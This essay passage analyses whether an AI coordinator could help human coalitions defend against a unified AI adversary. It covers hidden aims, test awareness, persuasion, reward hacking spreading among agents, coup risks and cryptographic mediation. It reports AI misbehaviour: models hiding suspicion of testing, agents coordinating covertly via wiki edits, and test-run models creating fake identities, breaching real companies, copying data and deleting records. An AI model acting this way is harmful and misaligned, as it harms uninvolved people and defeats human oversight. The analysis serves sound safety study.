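The institute also warned that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if they don't cheat more often. In the formula above, *L* would rise while *q* stayed the same. A more capable coordinator would make better plans, but coalition members would also need it to be more reliable.

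### Looking for hidden aims

A coordinator with hidden aims might behave perfectly in every exercise. If it completed 1,000 exercises without betraying anyone, members could ordinarily be 95% confident that it would betray someone less than 0.3% of the time. But this assumes that it behaves the same way in exercises and real attacks, which it might not do if it can tell them apart.

Researchers have found that models sometimes suspect they are being tested without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. At each step, a language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers. The tool uses two more copies of the model, one that describes the numbers in writing and another that tries to recover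 them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers match the originals, which pushes the first copy to include the relevant information in its descriptions.

Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers also had AI agents investigate a model with implanted bad aims, and the agents did better with the tool than without it. However, the tool's training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

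A coalition could not yet rely on such tools alone. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, does not consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It now concentrates on uses that could help with safety within 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift towards practical problems a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

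The older way to monitor a model is to read what it writes, including its reasoning, but this may be becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools for looking inside models therefore have to improve, partly to make up for what monitors can no longer learn from the text.

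If members cannot establish what a coordinator wants, they can still limit what it could do if its intentions were bad. The checks described earlier will catch a false total, whether it comes from a mistake or a lie. But a coordinator could also rig its random draws, and members can't tell from a single draw whether it was random.

The three defenders could avoid this by drawing the site together. With the sites numbered 0 to 9, each defender would choose a random digit and seal it in an envelope before any of them opened one. They would then add the digits and use the last digit of the sum as the site number. For example, 7, 5 and 9 add up to 21, so everyone would go to site 1. If at least one defender chose at random and kept the digit secret, every site is equally likely, whatever the other two did. This protects against rigging but not against leaks, because an adversary with a spy among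 the three could still learn the site once the envelopes were open.

When several plans pass every check, a dishonest coordinator could choose the one that suits the adversary best. Members could instead use the same kind of draw to pick the plan. The draw wouldn't help if the coordinator had left the safest plans off the list, which is one more reason to let members and outsiders propose their own.

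### Whether a coordinator could talk its members round

Checks on the coordinator don't work if it can persuade members to skip them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Tadepalli (2026) summarises the results in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and reports that the AIs moved people's views on policy questions about 5 points more than the experts did.

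People may also resist an AI's arguments less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

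Slow, covert influence seems much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

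Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. Tadepalli likewise found no evidence that AI persuasion was having comparable effects outside studies. A coordinator, however, has to discuss its plans as part of its job. When it explains to a power company why the company should give up two guards, it is having the kind of open conversation that persuaded people in the experiments. But the company has its own experts and a lot to lose, so it may be harder to persuade than a volunteer with a mild opinion about economic policy. Players in the bargaining experiments often overruled their AI advisers even on small matters.

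*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Coalition members would want a coordinator to persuade them of a good plan, but a plausible reason may rest on a claim they have no time to inspect.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the AI's advantage came from producing large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human response speed and message length. A coalition could therefore require short written proposals and fixed pauses before each vote. It could also appoint a member to argue the other side, since people dealing with an AI are less inclined to do so unprompted.

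### A common origin with the adversary

The coordinator and the adversary might come from the same developer, or from developers that trained their models in similar ways. In the worst case, as in Karnofsky's scenario, both have the same unintended goal, and the defenders have given their plans to the adversary.

A common origin can do harm even if the coordinator is loyal. An adversary with a similar model could study in advance where the coordinator tends to plan badly. This would not help it predict a properly random draw, and the defenders' guarantee of 0.1 already allows for an attacker that knows the exact probability of every site. But the randomness has to come from outside the model, as it does with the sealed envelopes.

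The usual remedy is to have other AI systems check the coordinator's work, but this helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of bad plans. If their errors are independent, both miss the same plan 1% of the time. If half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss it about 5.3% of the time. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot would not bring the figure below 5%.

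Checkers from different developers can also pick up each other's faults. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat was accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat, and when an AI reviewer rejected it, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

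The experiments are a good reason to keep checkers apart, although they involved cheating on tasks rather than checking someone else's plan. Each checker should receive the plan and the data behind it, but not the other checkers' drafts or verdicts. Catching a bad checker may not be enough if the others have already seen its work.

A more varied set of checkers can also be less reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places in Gray Swan's cheating test, so if a coalition's coordinator comes from one of these companies, there are few equally reliable checkers except from the other. A third developer's model might have different blind spots but cheat ten times as often. Members don't need another AI to check the parts of a plan that come with a certificate. An engineer at each organisation could write their own check, a few dozen lines of ordinary code that compare the shares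 with the groups' values.

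## Who controls the coordinator

Even a coordinator that is accurate, secure and free of hidden aims can serve some people at the expense of others. Somebody owns the computers it runs on, writes its instructions and decides which organisations may join.

### Favouring the owner

A biased plan can pass the same checks as a fair one. In the earlier example of two services that share a gate, each gets 6 if both guard it and 0 if neither does. If only one guards it, that service gets 2 and the other gets 7. The best plan that both have reason to follow excuses each service from guarding one day in four, and each averages 5.25.

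Suppose the two services are the police and the coast guard, and the police own the coordinator. They instruct it to excuse them every day, so they get 7 and the coast guard gets 2. The coast guard still has reason to obey, because it would get 0 if it held back too. A member that checked only whether anyone would gain by disobeying would not detect the favoritism.

The coast guard could notice the bias by comparing payoffs, but in a coalition with hundreds of sites, a small bias would look much like an honest judgement about who can best bear the burden. A government that hosts the computers would have further options, such as ordering the operator to cut off a foreign member.

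Organisations outside the coalition can lose even more. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) gives an example in which every player chooses 0 or 1. If at most one player chooses 1, everybody gets 0. If two or more choose 1, they get 1 each and everyone else gets −1. When 20 players all choose 0, nobody gains by switching alone, but two who switch together gain 1 each and the other 18 lose 1 each. A coordinator that served only those two would make it easy for them to agree to switch.

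Members may also forget how to manage without the coordinator. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand the systems that run finance, politics and science, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. A port could face the same problem on a smaller scale if its staff had not drawn up a patrol schedule for years. Regular exercises without the coordinator would preserve the skill, but members would have to accept worse schedules on those days.

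Binding agreements could also set off the race to make credible threats that Forethought warns of. In the gate example, if the police irrevocably commit to holding back, the coast guard's best reply is to guard, so the police get 7. Each service therefore wants to commit first, and if both do so at the same moment, both get 0. Forethought also warns that people might lock in important choices before they are wise enough to make them well. If early joiners write terms that favour themselves and any change needs their consent, later members may never get better terms.

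### Collusion and coups

Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots among the possible uses of confidential coordination tools, and warns that AI companies could use them to collude against the rest of society. Plotters must find each other in secret, and each is in danger if another talks. A system that matches people by their private wishes and keeps their negotiations confidential would make it easier for them to find partners and avoid exposure.

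*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. An AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and established democracies are also at risk.

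The first of these matters because, as *AI-enabled coups* notes, even dictators currently depend on other people to stay in power. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders. A coordinator that dispatches crewed boats keeps this check, because the crews can still refuse. If the boats have no crews, whoever instructs the coordinator needs far fewer people to agree.

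In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Wiblin (2025) summarises three routes to power: subverting an existing military, building a private force that AI controls, and using AI to dismantle checks on an elected government. A defence coordinator would be most useful for the first, since it would already have links to several armed services. Emergency powers that members granted during an attack could help with the third.

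These warnings concern AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. A program that only schedules patrols would be much less useful to plotters. The abilities that would make a coordinator useful against a powerful adversary also increase the danger.

### The case for building one anyway

Forethought argues that coordination tools could also let many people join forces against exploitation by a few, and let the rest of society organise against harms the tools themselves cause. It expects that speeding up some versions of these tools would do more good than harm, but it regards speeding up coordination technology in general as risky.

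Easier coordination probably helps large groups more than small ones. Five plotters form 10 pairs and can meet in one room, so they can manage without a coordinator. A group of 1,000 opponents forms 499,500 pairs and may never get organised without one.

Refusing to build a coordinator is also risky, because its potential members would still be at a disadvantage against a unified adversary, which needs no such tool. Forethought argues that without better coordination, competition will push AI developers to race ahead as fast as possible. It also expects others to build some coordination tools anyway, such as AI matchmaking, with too little care for privacy.

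The argument is weaker if only a few people have access to the best tools, and weakest for a confidential system that belongs to one government. It also assumes that the majority can withhold something its opponents need. A general strike can stop a coup because the new rulers need drivers, engineers and clerks. If AI can do those jobs, even a perfectly organised strike has less effect.

### Competing coordinators and separate delegates

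Having several owners can limit the power of any one of them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with multiple stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. Coalition members could then compare the coordinators' proposals and drop any provider whose coordinator favoured it.

If the coordinators act separately, however, the original problem returns. The three defenders succeed only if they all pick the attacked site out of ten. With one coordinator, their chance of success is 0.1. If two defenders follow one coordinator and the third follows another, both coordinators must independently pick the right site, so the chance falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With a separate coordinator for each defender, it is 0.001, the same as with none.

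The coordinators could share a single random draw, but they would also need to agree on the plan behind it. It would be simpler for several providers to propose plans and for the members to adopt one. Each provider would then need the members' private information, which could therefore leak from more places.

Forethought sketches another arrangement, in which every member has its own AI delegate and the delegates negotiate through a neutral mediator. A delegate studies its member's documents, asks about anything unclear and gets instructions on important choices. The mediator hears private information from every side and suggests deals without revealing it. The police's delegate would answer only to the police, so it could object to a plan that quietly favoured the mediator's owner.

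But Forethought considers it an unsolved problem to make a delegate serve its member's real interests instead of pleasing the member in the short term. A rich member might also buy a more skilful delegate than a poor one could afford. In the experiments described earlier, separate agents often did worse than a single shared agent, even when they could exchange messages. Someone still has to own the mediator. Forethought suggests a trusted third party for ordinary cases, and open code with cryptographic protection when the stakes are higher.

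### Replacing the coordinator with a protocol

For some tasks, cryptography can remove the need for a trusted party. In *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000), Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed how two players can perform a mediator's private random draw themselves. In their example, also a game of chicken, each player gets an average payoff of 3⅓, compared with 3 from the best fair mixture of the game's Nash equilibria.

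The same method works at the gate, where the fair plan amounts to drawing one of four cards at random.

| Card | Police | Coast guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guard | Guard |
| 2 | Guard | Guard |
| 3 | Hold back | Guard |
| 4 | Guard | Hold back |

As before, each service must learn only its own instruction, here its half of the card. The services write "guard" as 0 and "hold back" as 1, then take four steps.

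1. The police shuffle the cards and encrypt each half separately, with a key that only they can use to decrypt it. They send all four encrypted cards to the coast guard.
2. The coast guard picks one card at random without being able to read it. It disguises the police's half by encrypting it afresh, so that the police cannot tell which card it came from. It then adds a secret random digit, say 6, to its own half, which some encryption methods allow without decryption. It sends both halves back.
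3. The police decrypt both halves. Their own says 0, so they will guard. The other says 7, and they send that number to the coast guard.
4. The coast guard subtracts its secret 6 and gets 1, so it will hold back.

The police learn nothing from the 7, because it could equally be 0 + 7 or 1 + 6. (If a sum goes above 9, the services keep only its last digit.) The coast guard cannot read the cards, so it cannot choose a favourable one, and the police do not know which card it picked.

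The police could still cheat by encrypting four copies of card 3. To prevent this, each side uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that it followed the rules without revealing its secrets. Dodis and colleagues' full protocol needs only five messages.

The police also read their order first. If they are ordered to guard, they could stop the protocol before the coast guard learns its own order. The coast guard can deter this by threatening to hold back, which would leave the police with at most 2. The police expect 4.67 when they follow an order to guard, so they do better by letting the protocol continue. The threat is believable because, if the coast guard holds back, the police's best reply is to guard, which gives the coast guard 7.

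In other games, punishing a cheat hurts the punisher too, so the cheat may not believe the threat. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, proved that a protocol can replace the mediator in a two-player game without empty threats only if every instruction gives the player who receives it at least the expected payoff of that player's worst Nash equilibrium. Some games with four or more options per player have attractive mediated plans that don't meet this condition, and no protocol can fully replace a mediator for those plans.

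Larger coalitions must also allow for groups that cheat together. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* proves that members can replace a trusted mediator by talking among themselves if fewer than a third of them might collude. If messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive, the limit falls to a quarter. A coalition of 20 could therefore tolerate six colluders under the first limit but only four under the second. The lower limit is the safer assumption if an attacker can disrupt the network.

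Cryptography can raise these limits. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, find that members can come very close to replacing a mediator even if most of them might collude or act maliciously. This requires a public-key infrastructure, a system that lets members verify who owns each encryption key. They concede that members must then trust the key system instead of the mediator, but think this may be easier. Rival states in a coalition might then have to settle who issues the keys instead of who runs the coordinator.

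Protocols for many members can also require a lot of computing and many rounds of messages. Hubáček and Yeo's *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* proposes a simpler method for two players. A smart contract, a program on a public blockchain, holds a deposit from each player and publishes a plan. Each player then reports whether the other followed the plan, and a player reported for a breach loses its deposit.

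At the gate, the contract could require both services to guard every day. Hubáček and Yeo's formula sets each deposit at 2, which is more than the 1 a service would gain by holding back. Each service would get 6, more than the 5.25 from the private draw.

An attacker can read the published plan too. This does no harm if both services always guard, but it would ruin a secret patrol schedule. A service could also demand money by threatening to make a false report. Hubáček and Yeo show that plans with equal payoffs are safe from such extortion in a game played once, but their analysis assumes known identities and an outside court, which rival states may lack.

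These protocols carry out a draw, but someone still has to decide which cards to include. Interviewing members and judging what they could achieve together takes far more computation than cryptography can currently handle. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a capable AI model as the trusted party. The model would keep no memory between tasks, and strict rules would control what information could enter or leave.

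*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running such models inside secure hardware, which hides the computation and gives several parties tamper-resistant evidence of what it did. This would prevent an owner from secretly swapping in a biased model. Members would still have to trust the hardware, and evidence that the agreed model ran does not show that the model treats everyone fairly.

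### Sharing out the calculations

Members can also calculate group values themselves instead of leaving this to the owner. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* describes a scheme in which each member evaluates only groups it belongs to. The paper argues that an outsider has no stake in getting a group's value right and may have a reason to misreport it.

In the harbour example, the coast guard and the police together could prevent 9 break-ins a year. This gives the coast guard a strong position when it divides the gains with its actual partner, the electricity company, which can get at most 3 in any stable division. If the electricity company evaluated the coast guard and the police as a pair and reported 6 instead of 9, it could get as much as 4.

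Under the scheme, either the coast guard or the police would calculate this value. They would be tempted to overstate it instead, because that would strengthen their own claims. According to the paper, members might still misreport the groups assigned to them.

The scheme also assigns each group to only one member, to avoid repeating work. If 20 members each evaluated every group they belonged to, they would make about 10.5 million calculations instead of one million. But some repetition is useful as a check. For example, the electricity company could recalculate the value of the coast guard and the police, since it would gain by exposing an exaggeration. Checking every value once would double the work, and the members would need a procedure for settling disagreements.

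### Ratification and exit

Human approval is a more familiar safeguard. In one of Forethought's designs, an AI system proposes a next step, people approve it or complain, and the system revises it. More important decisions get more rounds. Members could use this process to reject a plan that favoured the owner, if they had the time and expertise to recognise it.

The voting rule strongly affects whether good plans pass. If each of 20 members independently has a 95% chance of approving a good plan, all 20 will approve it only 36% of the time, but at least 15 will approve it more than 99.9% of the time. Requiring unanimity also brings back bargaining, because any member can hold out for a better deal. Requiring only 15 votes avoids most of this, but lets 15 members put the burden on the other five. The coalition could require unanimity for its basic rules, such as the minimum protection for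 each member, and 15 votes for daily schedules within those rules.

The freedom to leave could protect the five members, because the coordinator's owner has a reason to treat them well if it knows they can leave. But a right to leave is of little use to a member that can no longer plan for itself, or whose records work with only one provider's system. Members can preserve their freedom by keeping copies of their data in a common format.

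Easy exit can also give one member too much power. If one of the three defenders leaves and chooses its site independently, everyone's chance of success falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so a member could demand large concessions for staying. The coalition could require 90 days' notice so that nobody could threaten to leave in the middle of an attack, but that would also trap members for 90 days if the owner began to abuse its position.

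### Advice, execution and authority

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. For a coordinator, the answer depends on what members hand over. If the coordinator proposes a patrol schedule and the members decide whether to use it, it is giving advice. If the members adopt the schedule and the coordinator dispatches the boats, it is executing a task. If the coordinator decides who must guard what and members cannot overrule it, it has authority to govern.

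Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that a common view inside Anthropic favoured surrendering some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over control to letting cars drive themselves once statistics show that this is safer. Critics told Axios that surrendering this power would put humanity on a slippery slope to losing its free will.

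Mills cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and had argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he had also said there would be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

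Rival executives objected to handing society over to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept such a handover. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. His colleague Dean Ball says many in the industry expect machines to replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thinks they expect this because it seems inevitable to them, not because they agree it is good.

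Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. As Castro reports, he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused Axios of blurring the difference between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

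In *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used about a gradual handover. Amodei had mixed views on automating tasks and accepted that there might need to be limits on how autonomously AI builds its successors. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

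Others disagreed about how much Amodei's denial settled. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) argued that it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) found the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements and called Axios's framing uncharitable. But Mowshowitz argued that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping humans in charge of superintelligence, and that the only better option he knows of is not to build it.

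Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for a coordinator, but a fast attack could make the two hard to separate. If the coordinator has ten seconds to send the last boat to one of two sites, it also decides which site to abandon. Members could keep that decision by ranking the sites in advance, although no ranking will cover every situation. They could also make the coordinator's power to dispatch boats expire every 30 days unless they vote to renew it. Members under constant attack might renew it every time, especially if they had forgotten how to manage without the coordinator.

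## Whether trusted coordination arrives before the threat

Votes, notice periods and renewals matter only if members have a coordinator by the time they need one. Premise 6 of the argument is that they will. Testing it means comparing when a trusted coordinator will be available with when the threat will arrive.

The coordination date is the first day on which a coordinator can compute good enough plans, coalition members have good evidence that it is trustworthy, and enough of them have adopted it. The threat date is the first day on which an AI could defeat defenders without such a coordinator.

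The threat date is about what an AI could do, and an attack may come later or never. But defenders can't count on a delay, because an AI that could win today and expects them to be harder to beat next year has a reason to strike now. Announcing that a coordinator is nearly ready could therefore prompt an earlier attack.

### How a finished tool can be late

The timeline below uses invented figures, in months from the start of a project to build a coordinator.

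| Event | Month |
|---|---|
| The coordinator can plan well enough | 12 |
| Tests have convinced members that it is trustworthy | 24 |
| An AI could defeat defenders who have no coordinator | 30 |
| Enough members have adopted the coordinator | 42 |

Coordination arrives 12 months after the threat, even though the software is ready 18 months before the threat. Writing the software in half the time would move coordination only to month 36. But if members spend 12 of the 18 months of adoption on legal agreements and staff training that don't depend on the test results, they could do that work during testing. Coordination would then arrive at month 30, the same month as the threat. Also finishing the software three months sooner would put coordination three months ahead of the threat.

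Arriving first also helps for only a limited time, because a stronger AI might later defeat even coordinated defenders. Suppose the attacker's strength doubles every nine months while the defenders' resources stay the same. A coordinator equivalent to 10% more resources would postpone defeat by about five weeks. One equivalent to doubling the defenders' resources would postpone it by nine months, and one equivalent to multiplying them by eight would postpone it by 27 months. The defenders' own AI would improve too, which would lengthen these periods, but a coordinator that helps only a little would still have to arrive at almost exactly the right time.

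### Reasons to expect coordination first

Forethought argues that even a small speed-up could be decisive, because AI is progressing so quickly that a few months can separate very different levels of capability.

The effect of a small speed-up depends on how close together trusted coordination and the threat would arrive. Suppose forecasters expect coordination to arrive 12 months after the threat, with a standard deviation of 24 months. If the errors follow a bell curve, coordination has a 31% chance of arriving first. Speeding it up by three months raises this to 35%. That gain is worthwhile if the alternative is a catastrophe, but the threat would still be more likely to arrive first.

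Forethought expects companies to build valuable applications fairly soon after they become possible. Extra effort might speed up the most profitable ones by only weeks or months, but it might speed up tools with few paying customers by many months or even years. A coordinator for rival states is probably in the second group. Its supporters could collect records of past negotiations for training, design tests of how well an AI negotiates, or persuade AI companies to set aside computing power for it. They could also work on its interface and reputation, which may hold it back more than the underlying AI does.

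Few people are building such tools. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* counts only a handful of projects and suggests that a few hundred more people should join them. In a field that small, one good team could noticeably change the coordination date.

Forethought also points out that one group can often speed up a helpful tool without anybody's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require consensus. This helps with building the coordinator, since a laboratory can write the software alone, but the coordination date also depends on organizations such as the power company choosing to use it.

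Coordination tools could also delay the threat. 80,000 Hours suggests that if AI tools for verifying agreements arrived a few months earlier, developers might settle safety commitments before they built dangerous systems. An agreement to slow down would involve a few leading developers and their governments, far fewer parties than a worldwide defence would. But those parties are rivals with much to lose, and each would need to trust the inspectors.

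#### Starting with part of the coalition

The coordination date requires enough members, but not necessarily all of them. Waiting for the last few can take most of the time needed to recruit everyone. Suppose 20 organisations decide independently whether to join, each with the same chance of joining in any given month and an average wait of a year. If the coordinator is useful mainly because members share warnings, the number of pairs of members it connects is a rough measure of its value.

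| Members who have joined | Average time needed | Share of all pairs connected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 months | 24% |
| 15 | 16 months | 55% |
| 20 | 43 months | 100% |

Fifteen members provide more than half the connections in just over a third of the time. A sensible project would recruit the most important organisations first, which could make the early coalition more valuable than these figures suggest.

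A partial coalition is much less useful where success requires everybody, as in the game with three defenders and ten sites. An attacker can also turn to the organisations that have not joined. Real organisations do not decide independently, and many would wait to see whether others joined, so membership could grow more slowly than the table shows in the early months and faster in the later ones.

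#### Gradual progress among the attackers

AIs' ability to coordinate with each other may grow gradually. The first AIs capable of serious attacks might then work together only a little better than people do, so defenders would start at only a small disadvantage. Power would shift towards groups of AIs slowly enough for people to notice the harm and pull back before it became extreme. Differences in how competing developers train their models could slow the process further.

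This argument requires people to notice the change, and an episode in 2026 gives some reason for doubt. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents appear to have coordinated through more than 15,000 edits to a programming website in May and June, and that nobody detected the coordination until late August. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents were sharing answers to timed tasks. A moderator had noticed the edits on 2 June and removed them as spam. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had stopped the agents, so the company may have known before the public did.

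The agents were cooperating on an assigned task, not plotting against anyone. But the signs of their coordination were on a public website, and the first person to see them had no reason to recognise what they were. People who don't know what to look for will miss gradual change in the same way.

People also have to act on what they notice. Governments have known about climate change for decades and still struggle to agree on a response. An AI with a temporary lead has a reason to strike early, so a gradual rise in ability could still end in a sudden attack.

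### Reasons to expect the threat first

Much of what a coordinator needs to know is also useful to an attacker. A system that can predict which patrol agreement the coast guard will accept can probably predict which bribe or threat would work on it. An advance in AI is therefore likely to give both sides this ability at about the same time. 80,000 Hours raises a similar concern that forecasting tools might make AI systems better at the kind of planning that could disempower humans. It considers fact-checking tools much safer to build.

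The social skills that help an AI mediate can also help it carry out an attack, because both a mediator and an impostor need to know what other people will find convincing. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

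If both sides gain the ability to plan together, the attacker can use it immediately, because ten thousand copies of one AI don't need a year of tests to trust each other or a vote to act. In the invented timeline, the defenders' software is ready at month 12 but protects nobody until month 42. Given that delay, the defenders will be protected in time only if an AI good enough to coordinate them appears at least 30 months before an AI good enough to defeat them.

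AI could become able to coordinate a coalition before it becomes able to defeat one, because defeating many organisations takes more than planning. An attacker may also need money, weapons, machines and access to guarded places, none of which a coordinator needs. But if AI progress speeds up, fewer months will separate the two abilities, while the legal agreements needed for coordination may take as long as ever.

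#### The pace of institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI's spread lags decades behind innovation in safety-critical areas. Port security and military alliances are such areas. A police force may need new contracts, insurance and a ruling on who is liable when a patrol goes wrong before it lets a coordinator direct its boats.

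Forethought also expects adoption to be uneven. Businesses have a commercial reason to use faster and cheaper negotiation, while diplomats will probably adopt it more slowly. Some of these tools could need a lot of computing power, so wealthy users might get them first. Coordinators could therefore be common in business long before the states that most need one are willing to use it.

The same delays could hold back the attacker, though probably by less, because an AI needs no official approval to break into computers. To get new factories or large shipments of equipment, it would have to work through people and institutions, unless it could deceive them. Slow institutions therefore postpone the threat date to the extent that a takeover depends on such things.

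COVID-19 vaccines show that a technology can go unused for years and then be adopted quickly in an emergency. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers had proved the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s, but that the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. A limited attack by an AI might create similar urgency among defenders. But an adversary that understood this would avoid giving a warning, and if its first serious attack were decisive, the urgency would come too late.

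Kapoor and colleagues say analysis should start with bottlenecks. If clinical trials are delaying new medicines, they ask how to speed up trials. Defenders could likewise ask how to speed up the adoption of a coordinator. They could agree in advance on the tests it must pass, and enact laws now that permit its use in an emergency. Kapoor and colleagues also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Manual controls and spare generators would help a port during an attack whether or not its coordinator was ready.

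#### A coordinator as strong as the threat

If only a very capable AI can help a coalition against a unified adversary, the coordinator could itself be the first system able to defeat the coalition's members. The threat would then arrive the day developers finished the coordinator, and building it faster would not make coordination arrive first.

Members could choose an older, weaker system that they have had time to test. But testing and adoption take 30 months in the timeline, so members would be using a 30-month-old model against an attacker that might be using the newest. Switching to a newer model would mean repeating at least some of the tests.

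Coalition members can avoid part of the wait for a trusted coordinator by trusting the model with less. A patrol scheduler, a shared random draw and a program that checks whether any member would gain by leaving are small software tools that cannot take over anything. Members could let a new and barely tested model propose plans, provided that these older programs check each plan and the model controls no equipment. Members could then coordinate sooner on tasks whose results they can check, but this helps much less with judgements about what an ally wants or whether an inspector's report is true.

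### The intrusions of 2026

Several laboratories disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, involving seven test runs. In each run, the model was told to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open.

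Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to reach a security company's database.

Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini used basic hacking techniques to enter three companies' systems in May. Meta disclosed a similar case in August, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of the UK institute's test.

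These incidents are weaker evidence about the threat date than their number suggests. The testing company Irregular was involved in the Google and Meta cases and in the first three that Anthropic reported in July, so one firm's mistakes account for much of the list. In the UK test, by contrast, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In that test and in Anthropic's four incidents, the models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that their public versions have.

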